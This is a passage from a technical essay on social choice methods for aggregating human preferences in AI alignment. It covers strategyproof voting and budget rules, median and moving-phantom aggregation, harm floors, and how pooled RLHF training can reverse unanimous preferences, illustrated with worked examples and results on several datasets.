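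To apply the theorem, give every option a feature of its own, so that weights can express any ranking. Each person gives their favourite a weight of 1, their next choice slightly less than 1, and everything else almost nothing, in decreasing order. Every ranking now corresponds to exactly one weight vector, so a method that turns these weights into a choice is also a voting rule. If the method is strategyproof, there are two possibilities:

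- The rule is a dictatorship. Suppose the dictator ranks a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The rule picks a, with a total utility of 1, although b would give almost k.
- Only two options can ever win. If everyone ranks both of them near the bottom, the total is almost zero.

Randomizing doesn't remove the limit. Gibbard also showed that every strategyproof rule that maps rankings to lotteries is a random mixture of rules that either depend on a single voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the single-voter rules as dictatorships. In their example, everybody has a different favourite but the same second choice, b, which is worth almost 1 to each person. Dictatorships never pick b, and the two-option rules rarely pick it if there are many options that could be the shared second choice. The expected total is then about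 1, whereas b would give almost k.

This step has a gap, because a single-voter rule need not be a dictatorship. Tossing a coin between Ruth's top two options is also strategyproof, and it would pick b half the time. A different example closes the gap for rules based on rankings. In it, each person has a long list of options worth almost 1 to them, b is at a random place on every list, and no other option is on more than one list. A rule that depends on one person's ranking then cannot single out b.

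With 26 people, 1/k is less than 4%, but this is a worst case with extreme disagreement and many more options than people. If there are three options and nobody's utility is negative, picking an option at random is strategyproof and achieves at least a third of the best total on average, even with a thousand people. In the heart study, where nearly everyone would probably have ranked the same policy first, even a dictatorship would have done well.

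### The pessimistic median

To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the set of possible results. Their method starts like that of Zhong and colleagues, with an estimate of each labeller's weights and, around it, a region that very probably contains the weights behind that person's answers. Two steps follow:

1. Choose one vector from each person's region and take the median separately for each feature. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set of median vectors.
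2. Score each policy under whichever of these median vectors is least favourable to it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

They prove two guarantees. The most that labeller i can expect to gain by lying is

C × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

and, if everyone is honest, average utility falls short of the best possible by at most

C × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

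Here k is the number of labellers, n the number of answers from each, d the number of features and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. C stands for constants that the paper doesn't specify. κᵢ is large if labeller i's questions give little information about some possible policy. It is defined over every policy because a lie could lead to any of them. κ* concerns only the policy with the highest welfare, and is set by the labeller whose questions cover that policy worst.

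Halving the possible gain from lying takes about four times as many answers. The limit on lost welfare is much weaker in small studies. For the heart study, with 26 people, six features and 40 answers per person, the limit's two terms are about 0.5 and 10, leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage. Reducing the larger term to 0.1 would take about 400,000 answers per person.

The other term is the loss from using the median when the goal is the highest average. It shrinks as more people take part, but only if the median of their weights approaches the mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that people's weights are independent draws from a common distribution in which extreme values are rare. Their proof also requires the distribution's mean and median to be equal, as in a symmetric distribution. If 60% of people give an objective no weight and 40% give it 0.5, the median is 0 and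 the mean is 0.2. Recruiting more people of the same kind won't remove the difference.

### If every feature can be set independently

The median is safe if the achievable results fill a box, meaning that a policy can set each feature to any value in its range, whatever the values of the others. The best policy for a given weight vector then sets each feature with a positive weight as high as possible and each feature with a negative weight as low as possible, regardless of the size of the weights.

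For an odd number of people, the median has the same sign as most people's weights, so the method is a separate majority vote on each feature. If Ruth wants more of a feature, an honest report counts as a vote for more, and reporting a larger number has no further effect. Reporting a negative weight could only turn the vote against her. Lying can help slightly when the method has to estimate the weights, because an error may give a weight near zero the wrong sign. But exaggerating a weight without changing its sign only makes such errors less likely, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it doesn't weaken their limit on lost welfare.

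Majority votes don't account for how much people care, and this can leave everybody worse off. Suppose the town must decide whether to allow music, advertising and bicycles on its buses. The three choices are independent, and banning something adds zero to each person's welfare.

| | Music | Advertising | Bicycles | Utility if all are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Omar | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
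| Nadia | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |

The median rule allows all three, although every resident would rather ban them all. It therefore violates Pareto even when everyone is honest, their vectors have the same length and the box assumption holds. The mean rule would ban all three. A larger town with the same mix of people would have the same medians and means, so the loss would not shrink.

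In heart allocation, the box assumption would leave respondents no reason to lie. The study allowed no negative weights, so if policies could reach every corner of the box, all respondents would favour the same corner, with the longest survival, the most transplants and the shortest journeys. Real policies can't reach every corner, because a heart that goes to one patient can't go to another. In the September simulations, even the hindsight optimum had a lower transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients than the current rule. If the results filled a box, the optimum would have been at least as good as the current rule on every objective with a positive weight.

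With language models, the weights can be negative, so people may want different corners. But for a model with 768 features, the assumption would require a policy for each of 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and nobody can adjust those features one at a time. The assumption fits a list of unrelated yes-or-no decisions much better.

### Medians and trade-offs

With only two objectives, the median is safe even without a box. Suppose weights add up to 1 and Ruth, Nadia and Omar put 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on punctuality. In the original choice between timetables A and B, A wins if the group's weight on punctuality is above 0.5. The mean is 0.57, but Omar prefers B and can make it win by reporting 0, which lowers the mean to 0.47. The median stays at 0.6 if he reports anything below 0.6. He could raise it by reporting more than 0.6, but a higher weight on punctuality would never lead to a timetable he likes better. The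 same reasoning applies to any set of options.

The median rule can still prefer the option with lower total utility. If Ruth and Nadia put a weight of 0.55 on punctuality and Omar puts 0, the median weight is 0.55, so the rule prefers the profile (1, 0), which has a total utility of 1.1, to (0, 1), which has a total utility of 1.9.

With three objectives, lying can pay again. Timetable S has the profile (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) and timetable T has (0.3, 0.5, 0.9):

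| | Punctuality | Coverage | Seats | Score of S | Score of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Omar | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Nadia | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Median, honest reports | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.545 | 0.575 |
| Median if Ruth reports (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Ruth wants S, but the medians of the honest reports favour T. Her weight on seats is higher than the median of the other two's honest weights, and by understating it she lowers the group's weight on seats from 0.45 to 0.20. S then wins, although Omar and Nadia both prefer T. If the options formed a box, lowering the group's weight on seats could only have hurt her. Here it helps her because more seats mean less punctuality. The same lie would have worked under the mean rule.

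### How an error in the weights affects the median

If every person's learned weight vector is within ε of the true one, each weight in it is within ε too. At least half of the people have a true weight on punctuality at or below the true median, so their learned weights are at most ε above that median. The learned median is therefore at most ε too high and, by the same argument, at most ε too low.

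This holds for each of the d objectives, so the error of the whole median vector has a length of at most

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = √d × ε

For the heart study's six objectives and an ε of 0.05, the limit on the median's error is 0.122, compared with 0.05 for the mean. The median's limit is higher because each of its entries can come from a different person. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Nadia have the weights (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and each person's learned vector is 0.05 too high on the objective where their true weight is the median. All three medians are then 0.05 too high, an error of length 0.087. Each entry of the mean is off by only a third as much, for an error of length 0.029.

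The argument also suggests that the factor k in the limit on lost welfare comes from the method of proof. Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the true weights with learned ones one person at a time and add up the k possible changes. But if every person's learned weights are within ε of their true weights, the median can't change by more than ε in total. A limit without k would require questions that measure every weight well, a stronger condition than covering the best policy.

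Independent errors also cancel less reliably in the median than in the mean. When people's weights on an objective are far apart, the median is one person's weight and includes that person's entire error. But a few wildly wrong vectors barely affect the median. None of these limits includes the distance between the true median and the true mean, which also adds to the regret if the aim is to maximise total utility.

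### Voting on a budget

Strategyproof rules exist for a related problem, in which people vote directly on how to divide a budget. Each person reports shares that add up to 1 and wants the result to be as close as possible to those shares, measured by the sum of the absolute differences (the *ℓ1 distance*). The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because a person's ideal division determines how they compare all the others, which rules out most rankings.

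The medians for each project may not add up to 1, and rescaling them so that they do brings back the incentive to lie. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) gives an example in which one of five voters wants to divide 100 units as (20, 20, 60). If everyone votes honestly, the medians are (10, 10, 60), which become (12.5, 12.5, 75) after rescaling. If she reports (35, 35, 30) instead, the medians are (10, 10, 30), and rescaling them produces the division she wants.

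Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, solve the problem with *moving-phantom rules*, which add invented votes called phantoms:

1. For n voters, add n + 1 phantoms to every project, all starting at zero.
2. For each project, take the median of the real votes and the phantoms.
3. Raise the phantoms on a fixed schedule, the same for every project, until the medians add up to 1.

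Different schedules give different rules. In their *independent markets* rule, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. In one of their examples, three voters report (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the medians add up to 1 when the phantoms reach 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6:

| | Votes | Plain median | Median with phantoms | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.467 |
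| Project 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| Project 3 | 0.5, 0, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the last voter reports (1, 0, 0), the distance between the mean and that voter's true shares falls from 0.87 to 0.80, but the result with phantoms doesn't change.

Freeman and colleagues prove that lying never helps under any such rule. If the phantoms stayed where they were, a false vote could only push a median away from the voter's true share, for the same reason as with an ordinary median. Suppose these harmful changes add up to 0.1. The medians may no longer add up to 1, so the phantoms have to move, but restoring the sum changes the result by at most another 0.1. Even if all of that second change helps the liar, it can only cancel the harm, so the liar ends up no better off than with an honest vote.

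### What strategyproof budget rules cost

*Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) measures a voter's utility by overlap, which is the sum over all projects of the smaller of the voter's share and the actual share. The overlap equals 1 minus half the ℓ1 distance, so voters rank divisions the same way under both measures.

If each phantom rises from 0 to 1 before the next one starts, the rule maximises welfare, measured by total overlap, and is still strategyproof. But it can let a majority take the whole budget. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, 100 voters want all the money to go to one project and 99 want it all to go to another, and the rule gives the second project nothing.

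A *proportional* rule would split the budget 100 to 99. Cembrano and colleagues require proportionality only when each voter wants to fund just one project, and they calculate how much it can reduce total overlap. Suppose three of nine voters support the same project and the other six each support a different one. Giving everything to the shared project maximises welfare, with a total overlap of 3. The proportional division gives that project a third of the budget and each of the others a ninth, for a total overlap of 3 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/9 = 1.67. The welfare-maximising total is 1.8 times as large.

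In general, the best proportional rules lose at most a factor of

n / (2√n − 1) for n voters, and (√m + 1) / 2 for m projects

With 26 voters and six projects, the two limits are 2.83 and 1.72. The smaller one applies, so such a rule always keeps at least 58% of the maximum.

Cembrano and colleagues introduce a strategyproof rule, UtilProp, that meets both limits. Its phantoms also rise one after another, but they stop at 1, (n − 1)/n, (n − 2)/n and so on. No other proportional moving-phantom rule ever gives a higher total overlap. For the three voters in the table, UtilProp gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), with a total overlap of 2.0, compared with 1.9 for both independent markets and the mean.

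They also study a stronger form of proportionality, in which every voter controls an equal part of the budget and never has to fund a project beyond the share they wanted for it. Requiring this doesn't raise the worst-case loss for a given number of voters or projects, but no strategyproof rule that treats all projects alike satisfies it.

The loss is greater for anyone who favors the mean. Suppose half of the voters put all their weight on life years and the other half divide theirs equally among six objectives. The mean gives life years 58%, but every moving-phantom rule gives it 17%. Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2023), in *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation*, designed a rule whose gap from the mean never exceeds this one, about 42 percentage points, when there are six objectives. With two objectives, Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful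 Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a gap of less than 25 points.

People may not find every profitable lie. Puppe and Rollmann ran a laboratory experiment in which groups of five divided a budget among three projects, using either the mean or the rescaled median. Under the mean, many participants voted for extreme divisions when it was easy to see that this would help them. Under the rescaled median, opportunities for manipulation were hard to spot, and no participant managed to exploit them. Participants voted honestly more often than under the mean, though less often than the researchers had expected, and total welfare was significantly higher. A rule that is open to manipulation in theory may work well enough for a one-off survey, but a lobby with a computer could find the lies that these participants missed.

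### Close weights and good outcomes

In a budget vote, the shares are the outcome, but in the heart study the group's weights are only an input to an optimiser, and respondents care about the policy it produces. Suppose Ruth puts 0.6 on punctuality and the town must choose between the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1). A group weight of 0.45 is closer to hers than 0.8 is, but it leads the town to choose (0, 1), the profile she likes less.

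Moving-phantom rules are strategyproof for people who want the group's weights to be close to their own. Caragiannis and colleagues note that the rules can fail to be strategyproof for other preferences, even if each person has a single ideal set of weights and likes results less as they move away from it.

It fails in the choice between timetables S and T. With honest reports, UtilProp gives the town the weights (0.40, 0.15, 0.45), and T wins by 0.60 to 0.57. If Ruth reports (1, 0, 0), the weights become (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), and S wins by 0.60 to 0.54. By lying, Ruth gets the timetable she wants, even though the distance between the town's weights and her own doubles from 0.30 to 0.60.

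## Four datasets, several rules: the mean compared with lotteries, harm limits and pooled training

Ruth gained from her last lie because she cared about which timetable she got, not about how close the town's weights were to hers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Zachary Wojtowicz, Michelle Si, Finale Doshi-Velez and Ariel Procaccia, describes a model by the outcomes people get from its choices. It uses this description to compare the mean rule with a lottery over people, with limits on how badly anyone may do, and with the pooled training that is standard for language models.

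### The impact vector

Suppose the town lets a program accept or reject proposals to change the bus service. Half of them are express proposals, which raise punctuality by 40 points and lower coverage by 20. The other half are shortcuts, which raise punctuality by 20 points and lower coverage by 40. Ruth, with weights of (0.8, 0.2), gains 0.28 from each express proposal and 0.08 from each shortcut. Omar, with weights of (0.3, 0.7), loses 0.02 from each express proposal and 0.22 from each shortcut.

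The *impact vector* sums up what the program does:

impact = average over proposals of (chance of accepting − ½) × (change in each objective)

Because ½ is subtracted, a program that decides every proposal by coin toss has an impact of zero. The average proposal adds 0.3 to punctuality and takes 0.3 from coverage, so a program that accepts everything has an impact of ½ × (0.3, −0.3) = (0.15, −0.15).

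A person's gain from any one decision is a weighted sum of the changes, and the weights are the same for every proposal. The average gain is therefore the same weighted sum of the average changes:

welfare = w₁ × impact₁ + w₂ × impact₂

So two programs with the same impact are equally good for everybody, however much their individual decisions differ. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the impact to a list of quantities delivered, and each person's weights to the value that person puts on one more unit of each.

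| Express proposals | Shortcuts | Impact | Ruth | Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | (0.15, −0.15) | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.015 |
| Accept | Reject | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reject | Accept | (−0.05, −0.05) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Reject | Reject | (−0.15, 0.15) | −0.09 | 0.06 | −0.015 |

On a graph, these four impacts are the corners of a parallelogram, and the impacts of programs that accept only some proposals of a kind fill in the rest. With more kinds of decision, the shape has more corners, but it always has flat sides and is symmetrical around zero.

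Average welfare is the same weighted sum with the mean weights, here (0.55, 0.45), so the utilitarian optimum is the point of the shape furthest in the direction of the mean weight vector. The impact (0.15, −0.15) is further from zero than (0.05, 0.05), but it is nearly perpendicular to (0.55, 0.45). The optimum is a compromise that neither resident would have picked alone. Ruth gets the express buses, which she cares about most, and Omar keeps the stops that the shortcuts would have removed.

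Welfare isn't linear in the weights inside the program, because the paper's model accepts proposals with the Bradley-Terry probability. A model with the weights (0.55, 0.45) would accept 53% of express proposals and 48% of shortcuts, which is close to chance. If we multiply both weights by 100, it makes the right decision over 99.9% of the time. The vector's direction determines what the model favours, and its length determines how firmly. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) makes a similar point about RLHF with linear utilities, where two weight vectors with the same direction lead to the same trained policies.

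### A lottery over people

Under a *random dictatorship*, a lottery draws one person, and the model does whatever that person would like best. The rule is strategyproof because Omar's report matters only if the lottery draws him, and then it alone decides the outcome, so he has no reason to lie. The odds can differ between people, but the designer has to set them before seeing any reports.

The town could hold the lottery once and keep the result, or hold it again for each proposal. Both have the same average impact, so everyone's expected welfare is the same. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single weight vector can reproduce this impact, unless the impact is on the edge of the shape, where a single vector can get as close as we like but can't match it exactly. No one has to store a separate model for each person, because the randomness of one model's choices replaces the lottery.

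Suppose two more residents have the same weights as Ruth. Three of the four residents would then accept everything, and an equal lottery would accept 75% of both kinds of proposal. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% chance corresponds to a lead of ln 3, or about 1.10. The weights (1.83, −1.83) give this lead to both express proposals (0.4 × 1.83 + 0.2 × 1.83) and shortcuts (0.2 × 1.83 + 0.4 × 1.83). These weights reproduce the lottery on these proposals, but the weight on coverage is negative even though all four residents like coverage.

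More rules are possible here than well-known theorems suggest. Linear preferences over impacts are a narrower class than those theorems cover, so a rule has to resist manipulation by fewer kinds of voter. Gibbard's 1977 theorem on lotteries leaves only random dictatorships if people can have any preferences over the outcomes and the rule must also follow unanimous wishes. Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen reached the same conclusion in 2002 for another broad class, in which each person has one ideal point and strictly convex preferences around it.

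For example, the town could vote separately on each kind of proposal, using a rule under which switching a vote to yes never lowers the chance of acceptance. Ruth's welfare is a sum over the kinds of proposal, and her vote on one kind doesn't affect the others, so she does best by voting honestly on each. This is the box from the discussion of medians, with one side for each kind of proposal. A random dictatorship is the special case in which the chance of acceptance equals the share of yes votes.

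### What the lottery can lose

When Ruth and Omar are the only residents, an equal lottery between them accepts each proposal with probability one half, because they disagree about every one. Its impact is (0, 0), so each resident gets 0, compared with 0.05 under the mean rule. The mean rule does better because they care about different proposals, and the lottery's outcome doesn't depend on how much they care.

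A minority with strong preferences can fare even worse. Suppose ten residents decide each night whether to run a night bus. Victor works nights and gains 1 from it, while the other nine lose 0.05 each from the noise. Running the bus raises total utility by 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

| | Nights with a bus | Total gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | 100% | 0.275 |
| Equal lottery | 10% | −0.220 |

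Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can happen whatever the odds of the lottery. If at least two people count towards welfare and the impacts vary in at least two dimensions, some set of preferences leaves the lottery with at most 1% of the achievable gain, and the same holds for any smaller share. They also prove that the loss is at most the average distance between people's weights and the mean weights, multiplied by the greatest distance between two possible impacts. A lottery therefore loses little when people nearly agree.

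Kleine Buening and colleagues' limit of 1/k is compatible with a loss of everything because the two results use different zero points. A random dictatorship gives each of k people their favourite with probability 1/k, so it achieves at least 1/k of the maximum when no utility is negative. If each resident's worse outcome counts as zero, running the night bus is worth 1 in total and not running it is worth 0.45. The lottery then averages 0.505, about half of the maximum, even though the buses are the same.

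The night bus example also relies on Victor's larger scale, and range scaling would give him one vote in ten. But a common scale doesn't remove the problem, because Ruth and Omar lost everything with weights that add up to 1.

### Harm floors

The mean rule can also leave people worse off than a coin toss. With three residents like Ruth and one like Omar, the mean weights are (0.675, 0.325). The margin in favour is then 0.205 for express proposals and just 0.005 for shortcuts, so the program accepts everything and Omar's welfare is −0.06.

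Under a *harm floor*, the optimiser maximises average welfare while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a set level. A floor of zero is always achievable, since a coin toss gives everyone exactly zero.

| Rule | Express accepted | Shortcuts accepted | Ruth and the two like her | Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | 100% | 100% | 0.090 | −0.060 | 0.0525 |
| Floor of 0 | 100% | 45% | 0.068 | 0 | 0.0511 |
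| Floor of 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.0500 |
| Equal lottery | 75% | 75% | 0.045 | −0.030 | 0.0263 |

The floor of 0.05 is the highest that everyone can reach, so it also gives the max-min result.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor amounts to raising some people's weights in the average. Everyone starts with an equal share, here 0.25, and extra weight goes only to those who would otherwise fall below the floor. Omar needs only another 0.023, which brings his weight to 0.273 and makes the group exactly indifferent about shortcuts, because 0.005 − 0.023 × 0.22 rounds to zero. An indifferent group could accept any number of shortcuts, so the floor is also needed to determine how many it accepts.

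The extra weight also measures how much the average resident loses per unit increase in Omar's floor. Raising his floor by 0.01 loses the average resident 0.00023. The loss is very small because the town hardly cared about shortcuts. In general, as a floor gets higher, the loss per unit increase either stays the same or rises.

Designers can choose other floors, such as guaranteeing everyone at least what the lottery would give them, or limiting each person's loss to a share of the most that person could have gained. In a *public-spirited* version, people accept a personal loss if the gain to society is large enough.

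None of this stops people from misreporting their weights. If Omar claims to care only about coverage, the mean weights become (0.6, 0.4) and the program rejects all shortcuts. His true welfare rises from 0 to 0.05, and the other three are worse off. The floor also protects people only to the extent that the learned weights are accurate. If Omar's learned weight vector is off by ε, his true welfare can fall below the floor by up to ε times the length of the impact vector.

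### Pooled training and the random labeller

Standard RLHF pools everyone's answers and ignores who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that if the comparisons used for training have the same mix as the decisions the model will face, the trained model has the same impact on welfare as a simple lottery that draws one of the labellers for each decision and copies that person's answer.

At the best fit, the gaps between the model's probabilities and the observed shares of answers cancel out when we weight each comparison by the difference between its two options. The impact is built from those weighted probabilities, which proves that it equals the impact of the observed shares.

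In the town of four, 75% of the answers favour each kind of proposal. Pooled training therefore produces the weights (1.83, −1.83), the same as the equal lottery, and achieves half of the possible gain.

If people answer without error and everyone is equally likely to label any comparison, pooled training is a random dictatorship, and nobody gains by lying. If their answers are partly random, people can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Someone who would pick an option 70% of the time can pick it every time, which raises that option's observed share. People who label more comparisons also have more influence.

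The equivalence holds for a model that keeps the fitted probabilities. If a developer makes the model always pick the higher-scoring option, it no longer acts as a lottery. In the town of four, such a model would accept everything, as the three residents who agree with Ruth want.

A developer who knows who gave each answer, and can reweight people's answers separately for each comparison, can recover the mean weights from pooled training. This works because the score under the mean weights always lies between the lowest and highest individual scores, so some mixture of the labellers produces the probability that the mean weights would give. The developer can't make this adjustment when answers are anonymous and weighted equally.

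### When the fit overrules everyone

A pooled model can go against a unanimous preference, which a random labeller with the same impact would never do. Suppose one proposal in a hundred raises coverage by 10 points at no cost. All four residents always accept it. The best fit to the pooled answers is now about (1.90, −1.75), and the model accepts the proposal only 46% of the time.

The other 99 proposals explain this. Shortcuts offer less punctuality than express proposals and lose more coverage, yet three-quarters of the answers favour each type. A weighted sum can give both types the same score only if it counts losing coverage as a benefit. The free improvements are too rare and too small to correct this. The total impact still matches that of the random labeller, because the model accepts slightly more express proposals and slightly fewer shortcuts.

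This example depends on one kind of comparison being rare. Ge and colleagues, whose theorem on pooled training and Pareto was mentioned earlier in connection with reward models, show that the failure can occur without that. In their construction, everyone ranks all the options, so every pair counts equally. They start with three options that two groups rank in opposite orders and add a near-copy of each. Both groups slightly prefer one of the copies to its original. That copy and its original differ so little that the shared preference hardly affects the fit, and the large disagreements about the other options push the weights in a direction that reverses the preference.

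Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, get the same failure with four options and explain why. When people disagree about a pair, a model that is very confident either way incurs a large loss on the answers it gets wrong. Disagreement therefore keeps the weight vector short. Common comparisons, and those between very different options, have the most influence on its direction.

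The same construction violates a second standard, *pairwise majority consistency*. If the majority's preferences on all pairs form a single ranking, and some weight vector produces that ranking, then the combined ranking must match it. In the construction, the larger group's ranking is the majority's ranking on every pair, and that group's weights produce it, but the fitted reward reverses one of those pairs.

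### Which standard the mean meets

The mean rule satisfies Pareto when the weights are correct, so it picks the free improvement. With learned weights, it can fail only when the average lead is at most ε times the distance between the two options.

The mean rule violates majority consistency. Its result went against a two-to-one majority in an earlier example, and in the night bus example it goes against nine of the ten residents.

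This may not be a defect. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that with two groups, majority consistency can force the rule to adopt the first group's weights entirely when that group is 51% of the population, and the second group's entirely when the first falls to 49%. They suggest that a compromise might be preferable in many applications. The mean rule gives one, and a utilitarian would add that siding with Victor is the whole purpose of counting strength of preference.

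Pareto is much harder to give up, and there are several proposals for restoring it:

- Ge and colleagues build a ranking from the top down. For each place they take the option with the most head-to-head victories that some weight vector can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The result meets both standards. They also prove that with linear rewards, no rule that looks only at which option wins each head-to-head contest can guarantee Pareto, so the method has to know which preferences are unanimous.
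- Hollender and Kraiczy change the data. Pooled training satisfies Pareto if the comparisons cover every direction evenly and the two options are always equally far apart. Developers can arrange the second condition by rescaling, but the first may require new data. Majority consistency can still fail. More flexible rewards are not enough, since they find the same Pareto failure with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks.
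- Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate correction to each option's score and look for the smallest corrections that make the scores respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. Since nobody can correct an answer the model hasn't seen yet, a second version also penalises the weighted sum for every comparison it gets wrong without help. Developers would use only that sum.

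Nasipuri and colleagues tried their method on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements. They combined 500 such groups and counted how many shared preferences each reward reversed:

| | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
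| Their second version | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

This is some of the first evidence on how often pooled training reverses a unanimous preference in practice. Here it did so for about one unanimous pair in 45. The improvement is harder to judge, because Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the same comparisons they had used for fitting. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, a close fit is weak evidence about new statements. They also found an incorrect number in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but it is easy to correct and the theorem stands.

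Pooled training also does better when a single evaluator labels each comparison. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that it follows pairwise majorities in that setting. However, their work doesn't restrict the reward to be linear, and that restriction causes the problem in the town of four.

### Kidneys, food, trolleys and chatbots

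Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effects of these rules for four sets of real answers. Three are familiar: the kidney patient choices from the group that studied changing moral views, the food donation answers from *WeBuildAI*, and Moral Machine dilemmas, limited to visitors who had answered far more dilemmas than one session contains. The fourth is Community Alignment, a collection of more than 200,000 comparisons of language model responses by people in five countries. It is the main test case because 2,387 of its annotators gave at least 20 answers.

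For each person, they fitted a linear utility with the Bradley-Terry model. The kidney patients differ on five features, such as life years gained and years spent waiting. For the language model responses, a program turned each text into numbers and reduced them to 15 features that people can interpret.

| | Comparisons per person | New answers predicted | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by equal lottery |
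|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 57 | 74.5% | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 45 | 79.5% | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 41 points | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the gap between the two sides, so 66 points means an average split of 83% to 17%. The lost welfare is a share of what the mean rule gains over a coin toss.

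The lottery loses a good deal of the possible welfare gain, but far from all of it. If everyone feels equally strongly about a decision and the majority leads by a margin M, the mean rule always sides with the majority, while the lottery does so with probability (1 + M)/2. The lottery then gets a share M of the possible gain and loses 1 − M. The average margins in the four datasets would suggest losses of 34%, 40%, 48% and 59%. The actual losses are 14 to 18 percentage points lower, probably because the decisions with the widest margins contribute the most welfare.

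Wojtowicz and colleagues note that in the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on whether a feature is good or bad and differ in how much it matters to them. In the Moral Machine and language model data, many features have large numbers of people on both sides. They suggest that the lottery's losses stay limited because none of the four datasets shows the extreme pattern of a passionate minority against a lukewarm majority.

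The size of the loss, however, depends on how people split on the decisions that actually come up, so agreement on the direction of each feature is a poor guide to it. People broadly agree on direction in the food data, yet the lottery loses more there than with the language model responses. Ruth and Omar show how this can happen, since they both like punctuality and coverage but disagree about every express proposal and every shortcut.

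### Who loses, and what protection costs

With the language model responses, some annotators end up worse off than under a coin toss whether the model follows the mean rule, pooled training or the lottery. The harm grows as people's choices become more decisive, because the gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators widens.

Harm floors remove these losses by design, but average welfare falls as the floor gets closer to zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues show this decline in charts and don't give a single figure for it. Most of the decline comes from protecting a few annotators who would otherwise be below the floor. If one of them left the dataset, nearly everyone else would gain, because the model could move back towards the mean rule.

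Some of these few people may appear to have very unusual preferences only because their preferences were measured badly. When the researchers split each annotator's answers in half and used each half to estimate how each person's participation affects everyone else, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. For the Moral Machine, the correlation was 0.08. A floor gives extra weight to whoever appears to be doing worst, so, like the max-min rule, it tends to favor people whose welfare the program has underestimated.

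The Moral Machine results need particular caution because the fitted models correctly predicted only 60.1% of new answers. By the standard measure for such forecasts, their probabilities were less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%. Random errors in people's weights look like disagreement, which narrows the majorities and probably makes the lottery seem worse than it is.

At high levels of decisiveness, welfare varied least between people under the lottery, with pooled training a distant second. This doesn't necessarily make the lottery fairer, because it evens out welfare partly by shrinking everyone's gains and losses, and a model that always tossed a coin would make welfare perfectly equal. In the town of four, the lottery halves everyone's gains and losses compared with the mean rule, but Omar is still worse off than under a coin toss.

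The researchers also checked whether a linear utility was good enough by adding the square of every feature. This predicted kidney choices slightly better (89.1%) but food donations and the Moral Machine worse, with mixed results for language model responses. If the more flexible utilities were correct, the linear mean rule would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of welfare, far less than would be lost by switching to a lottery.

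This is reassuring about the shape of the utilities but not about the choice of features. If an annotator dislikes something about a response that none of the 15 features captures, neither the mean rule nor a harm floor accounts for it. The calculations also treat the comparisons in each dataset as the decisions the model will face. The free improvement in coverage was harmless to total welfare only because it was one proposal in a hundred. If such proposals became common after training, a pooled model would reject most of them, while a model using the mean weights would still accept them.
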